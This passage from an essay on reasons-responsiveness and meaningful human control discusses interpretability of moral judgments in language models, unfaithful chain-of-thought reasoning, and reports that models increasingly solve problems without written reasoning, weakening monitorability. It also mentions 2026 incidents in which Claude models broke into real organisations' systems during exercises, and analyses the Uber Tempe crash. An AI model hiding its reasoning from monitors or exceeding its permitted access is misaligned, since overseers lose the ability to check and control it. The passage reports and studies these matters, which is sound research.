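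When the prompt included "morally", the ten heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 times (0.84 to 0.96). So the models use the same heads for cruelty, rudeness and carelessness. When the researchers kept "morally" in the prompt and replaced the heads' outputs with averages, the models' preference for the better phrase fell by a median of 23% in moral pairs and 28% in pairs about other norms.

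The heads play a role even when no one's conduct is in question. Without the word "morally", they carried the same share for phrases about winning or losing a raffle as for phrases about norms like etiquette.

Using the same heads for different norms is not a fault. Psychologists disagree about whether people judge moral matters with a separate capacity or with a general one for evaluating conduct.

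### Features that followed the last word

The study also covered features, which in this kind of research are patterns of activation. Researchers find them by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate a model's internal state as a sum of a few patterns from a large set, called a dictionary. The team used 14 dictionaries from seven of the models and found between 37 and 222 features in each that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones.

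They then swapped the endings of the prompts for 91 of these features in Llama-3.2-1B.

| Prompt | Ending | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Other norm | "morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | neutral phrase | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |

The features' activation depended mostly on the last word. The 227 new pairs confirmed this in all 14 dictionaries, where descriptive phrases ending in "morally" activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" hardly makes sense, but it activated them almost as strongly as a phrase about mocking a child. Moral phrases without the word produced only 1% to 33% of the activation they produced with it.

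Smaller sets of features did respond more strongly to moral content. The researchers chose these features by comparing moral prompts with prompts about other norms. Both kinds of prompt ended in "morally", so the word could not distinguish them. In 11 dictionaries, descriptive phrases activated the features only 0.09 to 0.40 times as strongly as moral phrases did. But the researchers had selected the features for this stronger response to moral content, and the dictionaries captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair.

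A fairer test used half of the new pairs to select features, then removed those features while the model judged the other half. Without the word "morally", removing them reduced the preference for the better moral phrase by 5% to 10% in 4 of 10 dictionaries, and had little or no effect on the other pairs.

With the larger sets of features, a correlated feature nearly misled researchers rather than a model. Anyone who compared only the moral prompts with the original neutral ones could have mistaken detectors of a word for detectors of morality. The models didn't depend on the word, since they still clearly preferred comforting to mocking without it.

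The study also found that the information that a matter is moral is easy to find inside the models but seems to have only a small influence on the verdict. From the output of the ten heads, a classifier could tell which of the five kinds of norm a phrase involved in 83% of cases, compared with 20% by guessing. It did equally well with ten heads chosen at random. Yet the ten heads together contributed about the same share of the verdict whichever norm was involved. In the eight smallest models, the researchers removed a pattern associated with moral words from the internal state. In seven of them, this lowered the preference for the better moral phrase by 2% to 11%, and affected the other pairs less or not at all.

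These results come from tests in which the models predicted the next word after a short phrase. When the models instead had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", only six or seven of the 14 were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that patching shows whether a head can shift the model's judgment, but not exactly what the head computes.

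### An audit and a proposed criterion

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues audited one of the same 14 models in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, published in June 2026 and revised in October. They recorded which neurons were most active while the model answered 54 moral prompts. The Transluce platform supplied a machine-written description of what each neuron responds to, and the researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description matched a fixed rule.

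About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-related in each of the four groups of prompts, but their positions in the list differed more. The first ethics-related neuron was typically third in the two groups of trolley problems, where the model must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ninth in the other two groups. It was 78th for a question that asked the model to rank several moral foundations, even though that question is full of moral vocabulary.

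Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a concrete choice about harming someone may cause ethics-related neurons to rank highest, whatever words the prompt uses. That would be more encouraging than finding features that respond to the word "morally". But each neuron's score combined its activity on the prompt with its activity on the model's answer, so a neuron might rank high because of moral words in the answer. The study also had no non-moral prompts for comparison, so we can't tell whether 5% is high.

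The audit measured how common and active these neurons were and what the model answered, but not whether the neurons affected the answers. The researchers acknowledge this and propose a criterion for later work, which they call mechanistic alignment. A model meets it for a class of moral problems if the internal features that carry ethically relevant information cause its moral conclusions across changes in surface wording. The features need not look ethical. In a medical dilemma, they could be features for symptoms and treatments.

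Testing this would require interventions on the features, matched non-moral prompts, careful paraphrases, several answers to each prompt and human checks of the descriptions. Liga and colleagues did some of this for the same model, but only for its next word, not for a considered verdict.

The criterion is sensible, but its usefulness depends largely on what testers vary. In the town centre, the braking component's signal for stripes carries information about people and causes the braking. Only scenes that vary the paint would show that this is the wrong signal.

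A model could also meet the criterion but give the facts the wrong weight. For example, ethically relevant information causes Herbert, the personnel manager, to reach his conclusion, but he counts a bribe in an applicant's favour.

### Neurons that "speak for" a proposition

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, measure how strongly a neuron favours a proposition. They start with a set of sample cases, such as images with their correct labels. A neuron's *reasons vector*, x, lists its activation in each case. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", is the set A of cases in which it is true.

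The method treats each activation as a reason to think that the case at hand is that particular one. It begins with a probability b for each case, usually the same for all. It then multiplies the probability of case k by e to the power x_k, the neuron's activation in that case, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If b′ stands for the new probabilities, the strength with which the neuron speaks for A is:

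strength = ½ log { [b′(A) / b′(not A)] / [b(A) / b(not A)] }

This quantity is half the logarithm of the factor by which the neuron's activations change the odds of A. It is positive if the activations raise the odds, negative if they lower them, and zero if the odds stay the same. The vector for a group of neurons is the sum of their individual vectors.

Hornischer and Leitgeb mean reasons to believe something, not reasons to act. Even so, Graff would presumably prefer to describe the neurons in causal terms.

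They tried the method on LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits, which they trained to over 99% accuracy. Using 1,024 test images, they computed how strongly each neuron spoke for each digit. They then intervened on a hidden layer in two ways:

- **Away from the right digit.** They took images of a digit and the 20 neurons that spoke most strongly against it. They replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average activation. The network then gave a different answer every time, for every digit except 1.
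- **Towards a chosen digit.** They took images of other digits and the 20 neurons that spoke most strongly for the chosen one, and replaced each activation with m − 5a. The network then gave the chosen digit about 60% of the time, except when that digit was 3, 4 or 9.

Producing a particular digit is more impressive than spoiling a correct answer, which almost any serious disturbance could do. Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a network to strengthen its output neurons' support for the right digits. Its success rate in the harder test rose to between 60% and 80% for every digit. It was also more accurate on images altered to fool it. At the higher of two reported distortion levels, it classified 44.6% correctly, compared with 27.1% for an ordinary network.

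These experiments show that the neurons influence the output roughly as their strengths predict. Because the formula uses only activations and labels, the experiments do not show that a neuron supports a proposition by detecting what makes it true.

The 10,000 frames from the town centre illustrate this. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 when there are stripes and 0 otherwise, and another has an activation of 2 when there is a person and 0 otherwise. If every frame starts out equally probable, the strength is half the natural logarithm of a ratio: the average of e^x over frames with a person, divided by its average over frames without one, where x is the neuron's activation. The strength is ½ log(7.39 / 1), or 1.00, for the neuron that detects people and ½ log(7.33 / 1.06), or about 0.96, for the neuron that detects stripes. Both neurons therefore support "a person is in the road"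 with almost equal strength.

Intervening on the component that uses stripes would not correct the impression that it detects people. If engineers switched on its stripes neuron, the brakes would come on, as they would if the neuron represented a person's presence.

A sample in which the four scenes of the crossed design were equally common would correct this. The neuron that detects people would still have a strength of 1.00, but the neuron that detects stripes would have a strength of exactly zero. The method can therefore expose a correlated feature if the sample contains enough separating cases.

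A similar doubt applies to Hornischer and Leitgeb's experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They looked for neurons that counted toward positive or negative sentiment in film reviews, and altering a few of them reversed about 98% of the model's correct classifications. They chose the positive and negative examples with a program that scores sentences largely by the emotional charge of their words. A neuron that responded to cheerful words could therefore get a high strength for positive sentiment, even if it responded the same way to those words in a sarcastic review.

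### What a model writes about its reasons

A language model's written reasoning can be incomplete, though reading it seems a much easier way to look inside the model. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested such reasoning by adding a bias to the prompt, and models often gave reasons that didn't mention it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar problem without planting anything. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", which can't have the same answer. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200. In the printed example, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it still answered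 "no" 126 times out of 200. This time it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much less accurate on one version and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no". GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, about 13% of 4,834 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length before answering, had only two such pairs. A probe could partly predict the lean from a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. A probe alone can't show that the lean caused the answer, though, because the wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls.

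A good score on this test is also limited evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues note that consistent reasoning is necessary for an accurate account of the internal computation but doesn't guarantee one.

However, an explanation can leave something out and still be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a driver who says she braked for a child has given her reason, even if she looked up because a passenger gasped.

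Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by editing them, much as they patch activations. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If inserting a mistake into a crucial step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

Mayne and colleagues make a more positive case. They found that a model's explanations help others predict its answers to similar questions. To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, they replaced each one with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations corrected between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points more of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside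 observer lacks.

The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, correcting only 6.0% of the wrong predictions about them, compared with 42.8% of those about diabetes cases. Mayne and colleagues point out that these figures are averages, and that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models need it less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

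One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in architecture.

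If a model can work this way, editing its written steps might leave the answer unchanged, and researchers would learn only that the answer came from somewhere else. To find out where, they would have to intervene on the model's activations. Outsiders generally can't do this with GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI has not released its weights.

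## Whether a human-machine system can respond to reasons when a component does not

A component that relies on a correlated feature can belong to a larger system that still gets the right result. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, was one such component. He seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answer with his hoof when his owner, Mr von Osten, or another questioner set a problem.

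The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, compared how the horse answered when the questioner knew the answer and when he didn't. In one series of tests, Hans had to tap the number on a card. He was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. In another series, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so neither man knew the total. Hans gave the correct total in 3 of 31 tests. When the men repeated the tests knowing the totals, Hans was right in 29 of 31.

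Hans was watching the questioner. After setting a problem, questioners leaned forward slightly to look at his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could use these movements to produce any answer. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the horse had tapped 14 times, Hans answered 14.

So Hans responded to a head movement, not to the sum. But when the questioner knew the answer, the behavior of the horse and questioner together varied with it. If the answer had been eight instead of seven, the questioner would have moved one tap later and Hans would have stopped at eight. The pair therefore met both of Nozick's conditions, and it also detected the answer, because the questioner had worked it out.

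But nobody stopped the tapping *because* seven was the answer. The questioner didn't know that he was moving his head. His thought of the answer caused the tapping to stop without being his reason for stopping it. Davidson's climber loosened his grip in the same way, because the thought of letting go unnerved him. When a driver sees a child and brakes, however, the child's presence is the driver's reason for braking. A car and its driver could therefore meet all three standards, even if the car's braking component meets none of them.

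People can easily credit the wrong part of such a system. When Pfungst tested the horse Hans on the calendar, Hans gave the right day of the week for 4 of 14 dates. The horse's keeper, who happened to be present, knew the days for those dates. With more distant dates, the keeper and the horse both failed.

### The argument from component to system

The case for judging the system separately from its components runs as follows:

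1. Reasons-responsiveness belongs to the whole process that produces an action, not to each of its parts.
2. One part of a process can supply what another part lacks.
3. So a system can respond to a reason that one of its components misses.

Premise 1 fits Fischer and Ravizza's account and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, both of which apply to a whole process. A process can respond to reasons even if one of its parts works poorly, just as a driver who is deaf in one ear can still respond to a siren.

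In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) seem to ask for more, writing that each element of a system should be "maximally responsive to reasons". They also allow that a system's responsiveness may come from the people in it, and they treat control as a matter of degree, so one bad component need not deprive people of control. On this reading, the component that uses crossing markings is still defective and worth repairing, even in a car whose driver makes up for it.

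Premise 1 also doesn't specify where the system ends. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, includes designers, regulators and society among those who can control an automated vehicle, because they can change its design and the rules it follows. That makes sense for many purposes, but if we also count accident investigators and the engineers who act on their findings, nearly every system eventually responds to pedestrians, even if it does so only after killing one. The question about the child on the country lane concerns the process that could still stop the car before it reaches her.

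Premise 2 is only that one part *can* make up for another. The compensating part needs independent access to the fact. Hans's questioners had that access when they knew the sum, but a supervisor who only presses a button when a light comes on lacks it if the faulty component controls the light.

The 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems raise the same problem for human supervisors. Whoever set up the exercises apparently didn't know that the models had internet access. Anyone who relied on the intended configuration would have been no better able than the models to discover this, and possibly less able, because the models were receiving evidence that the systems were real.

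The other part also needs enough time to act and the authority to override the component. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe aircraft systems that steer two planes away from each other. Pilots normally defer to these systems in an emergency because there is little time, but a pilot can override them, for example when the other pilot has clearly done so.

A fence along the lane could help without meeting any of these conditions. It wouldn't detect anyone, but it would keep people out of the lane, so the component wouldn't need to detect them. The people who put up the fence would have responded to the danger in advance.

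### Supervision in numbers

A component that still relies partly on crossing markings might miss 30% of the people who are in the road away from a crossing, or 300 out of 1,000. If an attentive driver notices 90% of those 300 in time, 30 remain undetected, or 3% of the 1,000. If the driver instead relies on the component and notices only 20% of them, 240 remain undetected, or 24%.

Both cars have the same component. With the attentive driver, the system responds fairly well to people away from crossings, though a 3% failure rate is still far too high for a public road. The system with the other driver does only a little better than the component alone.

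These figures depend on how often the driver notices people whom the component has missed, which may differ from how often the driver notices people in general. A driver might notice 900 of the 1,000 people and overlook 100. If those 100 are spread evenly, about 30 of them are among the people the component misses, so 3% again remain undetected. But if the driver and the component both tend to miss people in dark clothing at night, all 100 might be among the 300 the component misses. The driver would then catch only two thirds of those 300, and 10% of all the people would remain undetected.

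The driver may miss people in the same places the component does, because paint can affect a driver's attention even though it doesn't affect eyesight. Drivers tend to expect people at crossings, and a driver who looks up mainly at crossings will be least attentive away from them, where the component is weakest.

Reliance can also lead a driver who has watched the car brake correctly for months to treat its not braking as a sign that the road is clear. This sign is excellent in the town centre but worthless on the country lane, where the component doesn't brake whether or not a child is in the road. The driver then no longer has independent access to whether a child is there, even with perfect eyesight and a clear windscreen.

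For the same reason, improving the component doesn't always improve the system. Suppose the component misses 30% of people away from crossings, and engineers reduce this to 10%. The driver, who now sees it fail less often, pays less attention and catches 20% of its misses instead of 90%. The share of these people whom neither the component nor the driver detects rises from 3% to 8%.

### The crash in Tempe

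On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives the details in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software predicted where people and vehicles would go partly by assigning them goals. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crossing. It could still predict that such a person would cross the road, but only from their movements and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

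In Herzberg's case it never did. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and kept switching between classes, including "bicycle". Each time the class changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object and failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

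This resembles the braking component's use of crossing markings, because the software treated a crossing as a sign that someone would cross. But the NTSB describes this as part of the system's design and does not say the software learned it from data. It was also not the only fault. In one passage, the investigators write that the software failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crossing. Their later analysis lists the wrong classifications, the discarded history and the missing goal as separate problems. The later account fits their technical description better, because in that description the crossing affects the goal and not the class.

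When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, its engineers had programmed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency, and then to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. With 0.2 seconds left, it couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

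Other parts of the system could have made up for the software. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The car's own braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

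The operator was the main safeguard, and she met all three conditions for making up for a component that does not respond to reasons. She had independent access to the fact, since the street was lit and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg during those 5.6 seconds. When police later drove the same car towards an officer in similar clothing at the same time of night, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet. The operator had the authority to override the software by braking or steering, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

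But about six seconds before the impact, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, and looked up only in the last second. She had spent 34% of her time looking there while the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed she had not touched it around that time. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

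The three conditions, then, establish only that a person *could* make up for a component. The system probably could have responded to Herzberg, but a safety case has to consider how often operators actually use the abilities they have. Fischer and Ravizza's account of reactivity would be a very poor standard for this, because under it a single scenario is enough.

Lapses of this kind were predictable. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software in control. Uber had also stopped sending a second employee to log events, which left one person to do both jobs. In about the ten months before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it checked the recordings infrequently.

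Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also went back to putting two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Together, these safeguards made the system less dependent on one operator.

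### Whose reasons the system should track

The supervision figures are based on the assumption that a system should respond to a person in the road. Most writers on meaningful human control say that a system should respond to *human reasons*, but they disagree about what those are.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what a system does. Intentions to brake or steer right are at the near end. Plans, such as driving home, are further away, and the norms and values of a society are further still. More distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car through nearer ones. For example, someone who wants to get home has to make a series of turns but rarely plans each of them in advance.

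They apply the scale to a 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver when his car, in Autopilot mode, failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake, so it responded to his nearest intentions. It didn't respond to his more distant intention to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor found another way to keep him safe when he failed to take over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can give people more control if it makes the car respond better to such reasons.

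For example, they suggest that a car might respond to the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. They imagine John, who is tired and wants to drive past a wrecked car. His car takes control and pulls over, because his duty to help outranks his plan to go home. They don't insist on this ranking and accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

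Suppose a delivery company uses the component that relies on crossing markings. The operator's plan is to deliver parcels on time. The component suits this plan because it never stops for people on country lanes, who usually get out of the way. The operator knows that some people won't be able to move in time and has decided to accept that risk.

If only the operator's plans matter, the shortcut isn't a failure, because it makes the car do what the operator wants. On the scale that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose, the result depends on which other people's reasons are included. In Arizona, for example, one statute requires people who cross away from a marked or unmarked crossing to give way to vehicles, and another requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian. A component that ignores people away from crossings might seem to suit the first statute, but it conflicts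 with the second. In a country with only the first statute, a designer who considered just the operator and the law might find no conflict.

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions and plans are the wrong things to track. At best, they belong with motivating reasons, which he takes to be mental states that can rest on a mistake.

Veluwenkamp argues that theories of responsibility have to be about normative reasons. A drug addict acts on a strong desire for the drug and a true belief about how to satisfy it, so her behaviour follows her motivating reasons very well. She lacks control because she can't respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. A theory of human control that borrows from Fischer and Ravizza should therefore require systems to respond to such facts too. He would keep the scale but put normative reasons on it, since these can also be near or distant.

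On his view, the delivery company's shortcut is a failure whatever the operator plans. A child in the lane is a reason to brake, and neither the delivery schedule nor a gap in the law changes that. This seems the better answer, because if a system counted as responsive whenever it suited its operator, one that failed to brake for pedestrians would count as responsive if its operator didn't care about them.

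Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept something close to that result. They discuss a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. In their view, the weapon is under human control because it tracks the commander's reasons, even though these are the wrong ones. They want to avoid concluding that nobody controlled the attack, which would give the commander an excuse.

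Veluwenkamp has another way to avoid it. He points out that tracking can't identify who is responsible if everyone has the same reasons. For a classical utilitarian, the fact that braking would prevent suffering is equally a reason for the designer, the operator and the passenger, so a car that responds to it isn't responding to any one person's reasons in particular. Of the options he considers, he finds it most plausible that tracking concerns only how the system should behave, and that tracing alone settles who is responsible. The commander's weapon would then fail to respond to the relevant reasons, but the commander would still be responsible for using it.

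Veluwenkamp's proposal has not settled the matter. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that writers still use "reasons" for goals, plans, norms and values, and sees some benefit in this because designers can adapt the idea to different uses. He leaves open which types a system should track. Calvert still describes tracking in terms of human reasons and intentions. Veluwenkamp's version is also harder for engineers to apply, because people may disagree about what really counts in favour of an action, whereas engineers can ask operators about their plans.

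### Responsibility for a known shortcut

The tracing condition requires someone who can understand both what a system does and that others may hold them to account for it. A known shortcut can split this understanding between different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody understands both, which creates a responsibility gap.

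Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a similar arrangement for cars. A manufacturer knows drivers may not be able to take over in time, but has them accept terms and conditions that make them responsible for accidents. The drivers know they have accepted responsibility, but they overestimate both the car and themselves. The contract may affect who pays, but it doesn't give drivers the knowledge or ability they lack.

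It also doesn't remove the designers' responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Designers are in a similar position if they release a braking component knowing that it doesn't respond to people away from crossings. They can do nothing when the child runs into the lane, but they could have repaired the component, kept the car off such roads or added another detector.

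Warning the operator is a weaker remedy. An operator who knows about the shortcut can watch for people on country lanes, and is partly responsible for failing to do so. But the designers also have to consider whether people can keep watching for hours while almost nothing goes wrong. If the designers know that operators typically catch only 20% of the component's misses, they can't justify planning for 90% just because they gave a warning.

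Designers may also be responsible for a shortcut they never discovered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition covers people who understand a system and people who are "in the position to understand" it. A separate check of the 50 frames of people away from crossings would have revealed the invented component's fault, so its developers' ignorance is a poor excuse. Ignorance would be a better excuse if no reasonable test would have exposed the feature the component relied on. Even then, the NTSB's general advice would apply: developers should expect failures in experimental systems and provide several layers of protection against them.

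In Tempe, Uber almost certainly knew that people cross roads away from crossings. Its operator training included motorised dummies that did this, and operators said they routinely met such pedestrians. But the software Uber was running did not assign these pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

The operator's responsibility is harder to assess. Kozlovski writes that arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not satisfy the tracing condition, because that person also needs suitable training and a real opportunity to act. Uber's operator had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and she could have taken control at any time, so she seems to bear some responsibility for looking away. That doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility for relying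 on one person with little supervision to stay alert in a car whose other emergency braking it had switched off.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign blame or legal liability. According to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), Uber faced no criminal charges and reached a settlement. Neither outcome determines whether Uber was morally at fault, since prosecutors need evidence of a crime, and a company can be at fault for a foreseeable death without having committed a crime.
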